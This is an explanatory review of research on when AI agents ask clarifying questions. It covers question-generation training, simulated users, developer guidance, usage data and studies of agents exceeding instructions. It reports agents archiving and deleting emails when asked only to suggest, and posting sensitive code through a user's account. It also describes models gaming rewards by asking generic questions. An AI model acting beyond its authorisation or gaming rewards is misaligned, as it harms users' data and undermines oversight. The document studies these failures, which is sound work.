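Reports of software problems often lack several details, so an agent has to decide which to ask about. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed different kinds of information from problem reports and had a coding agent attempt 700 of the resulting tasks without asking anything. It solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when the reports were complete.

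The researchers then built a statistical model that predicted success from the kinds of information left in each report. They used Shapley values, which divide credit among factors that act together, to estimate how much each kind contributed. Error details, such as an error message or a record of where the program crashed, contributed most, averaging 0.183. Guidance on how to write the fix came second at 0.098, and a description of what the program should do scored 0.057. A crash record may help because it points the agent to the right part of the code.

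The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the researchers treat the order as indicative only. They also argue that the details people most often leave out are not the ones that matter most, but the paper gives conflicting figures for how often details are missing. The share of vague reports that lack error details is 65% in one table and 33% in the text.

The researchers used these estimates to train Clariti, a model with 8 billion parameters that writes questions for a coding agent. It earns rewards for four things:

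- avoiding questions that the report already answers
- asking about this particular problem instead of reusing a template
- asking for things the user can plausibly supply
- asking about the kinds of information that contribute most to success

The order matters because a set of questions that fails an early check gets no reward for the later ones. Without this rule, the model could score well on the third reward by asking about things the user had already written down.

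| Who wrote the questions | Problems solved | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Clariti | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody (complete report) | 41.6% | 0 |

This test covered 250 problems, so the gap between Clariti and GPT-5 is about three problems. Clariti's main improvement was reaching its result with 41% fewer questions. It used 26% of its questions to ask about error details, compared with 10% for GPT-5.

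Training without the third reward lowered the success rate to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. The researchers think that questions the user can't answer do harm by cluttering what the agent has to read. Even with all four rewards, only about 37% of Clariti's questions asked for something that was missing from the vague report and present in the complete one, so a user could expect to have a useful answer to about one question in three. GPT-5's share was almost the same.

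### Training with simulated users

All of these studies measured success with simulated users. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, most simulated customers made an agent appear to perform better than it did with people, so it is unclear how well the trained models would do with real users. The CIGAsk paper lists noisy and human replies among the topics still to study.

An unrealistic simulated user does more damage in training than in a test, because the model learns from it. Deng and colleagues found that if the simulated user gives away the goal in response to any question, a model can earn high rewards by asking generic questions. They therefore trained with a strict user who reveals a detail only when the question is specific and relevant. One drawback is that a real person may answer "Is there anything else I should know?" with the fact the agent needs, but a model trained with the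 strict user isn't rewarded for asking it.

In Clariti's training, a question counts as answerable if the original problem report contains the answer. The researchers acknowledge that a real user may know more or less than that. None of the rewards depends on how long a person needs to find an answer, so a question that requires running the program again can be rewarded as highly as one that asks only for a version number.

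### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

Developers also write down how their models should handle unclear requests. In its Model Spec, OpenAI wants models to make safe guesses, state their assumptions, and ask questions "when appropriate". It considers questions useful in a live chat but undesirable when the model's output goes straight into another program, which can't reply.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how the model should behave and why. Under this document, Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal. For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten. Claude should avoid assuming too much about what people "really" want, and should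 ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

Under the constitution, Claude should also look for ways to keep working during long tasks it carries out alone, because waiting for a person can take a lot of time. For example, it can send a question and carry on in the meantime, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It should be especially careful with destructive actions. The moment just before one is usually when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

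Like the value of information, these rules mostly favour guessing when a mistake is easy to fix and asking when it isn't. But "when appropriate" and "genuinely ambiguous" leave the model to decide how much doubt justifies an interruption, and neither phrase refers to the stakes. The constitution's separate caution about destructive actions would cover cases like the agent that was 97% sure the person wanted the reports deleted.

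Companies that build products on these models can change how readily a model acts on an unclear instruction. Anthropic's prompting guide for the Claude 4 models offers two opposite instructions. With one, Claude infers the most useful action when the user's intent is unclear and goes ahead, using its tools to find missing details. With the other, it sticks to research and recommendations until the user clearly asks for changes. The same request about old reports could therefore lead one product to archive them and another to list suggestions.

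OpenAI's 2025 guide to prompting GPT-5 includes a sample instruction for agents that is stronger still. It tells the agent not to stop to confirm assumptions but to choose the most reasonable one, proceed, and document it for the user afterwards. However, the guide also recommends that an agent check with the user at a much lower level of doubt before making a payment or deleting a file than before running a search. This is a rough version of the value-of-information rule that uses the choice of tool to estimate the size of the possible loss. It is easy to apply, but it would treat deleting a temporary file and deleting a signed contract alike.

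### Vague requests in real conversations

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University analysed 249,834 conversations people had with Claude in April and May 2026 in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. They worked with anonymised summaries that Anthropic's software produced. Anthropic says they were free to publish results it might find inconvenient.

They found *friction*, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. In 42.0% of those, or about 21% of all conversations, the user made a vague request and the model misinterpreted it. Among the conversations with friction, the cause was a vague request alone in another 18.8%, the limits of the model's abilities in 28.5%, and made-up facts in 8.3%.

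Not every conversation with friction failed. Users tried to fix the problem in 79% of them, and when they corrected the misunderstanding directly or supplied what was missing, 62% of the conversations ended productively. The definition of friction also includes rounds of clarification, so a sensible question from the model could have added to the total.

A language model did the labelling, and there is little evidence that its labels were accurate. For each measure, the researchers compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations. The two sets of labels initially agreed 56% of the time, and the researchers then refined the model's instructions until the labels matched on all ten. This doesn't show how accurate the labels were on other conversations.

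People put more effort into requests when a mistake would be serious. High-stakes conversations averaged 12.4 turns, versus 6.5 for trivial ones, but the researchers' score for specificity of wording was only about 20% higher. Much of the extra detail may therefore come out during the conversation. An agent that works alone for an hour after one message misses that exchange unless it starts one. The study covered only the chat website and excluded Anthropic's agents, so it can't show how often those agents misread instructions.

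### When a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when tasks are ambiguous. It reports that in a sample of 500,000 sessions, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software company that wrote about the results, Claude Code asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

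Anthropic also had Claude classify why the agent stopped and why people interrupted it. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
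| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly about a vague request. Many of the stops to offer a choice between approaches probably also clarified the request, since picking one of two designs reveals what the user wants. Some of the 32% of interruptions for missing context or corrections may have come where the agent should have asked and didn't. Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements, which suggests that users interrupted more often over what they had wanted all along than over something new.

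Anthropic warns against reading too much into the higher rate of questions on complex tasks, because Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. The data also don't include what would have happened if the agent had carried on, a comparison that CLEAT makes in training. A high rate of questions on hard tasks would fit good judgement and a habit of asking whenever a task looks long equally well.

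### Agents that go beyond a clear instruction

An agent that exceeds a clear instruction can appear to have misunderstood it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent returns a list of suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. The word "suggest" was clear, so the agent needed to stay within the instruction rather than produce a better list of possible readings.

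The researchers collected 44 real cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions and built 286 test tasks from them. An agent could complete each task without overstepping, but nothing in the software prevented it from overstepping. Across four models and three harnesses, agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was almost the same with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high (19.1%), so more reasoning didn't reliably prevent overstepping.

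A simulated user was available throughout, and agents consulted it before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and task type. It doesn't prove that asking prevented violations, because the agents chose when to ask and may have asked more often on tasks with less temptation to overstep. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised action that an agent proposed, while a busy person might approve one without reading it closely.

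Some cases fall between misreading an instruction and ignoring it. In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why some code won't compile and lets it consult an online forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply that contains sensitive code. "Consult" most naturally means reading, but it can include asking for help, and the agent could have asked which the user meant. By contrast, when a user asks for suggestions about emails, it would be pointless for the agent to ask what "suggest" means. If the agent thinks the emails should be deleted, it can ask for permission, and the software can block deletion until the user agrees.

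In one study of Reddit posts, complaints about agents acting without confirmation were more than three times as common as complaints about needless questions. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way the user didn't expect. Of these, 7.5% involved agents that exceeded the scope of the task, 4.2% involved agents that acted without confirmation, and 1.2% involved agents that asked needlessly.

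That ratio doesn't measure how often each problem occurs, since people are more likely to post about losing a folder than about answering a tedious question. But Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents, who considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. If they are right, an agent can't count on users to catch a serious mistake afterwards, which makes it more important to ask for approval before a destructive step.
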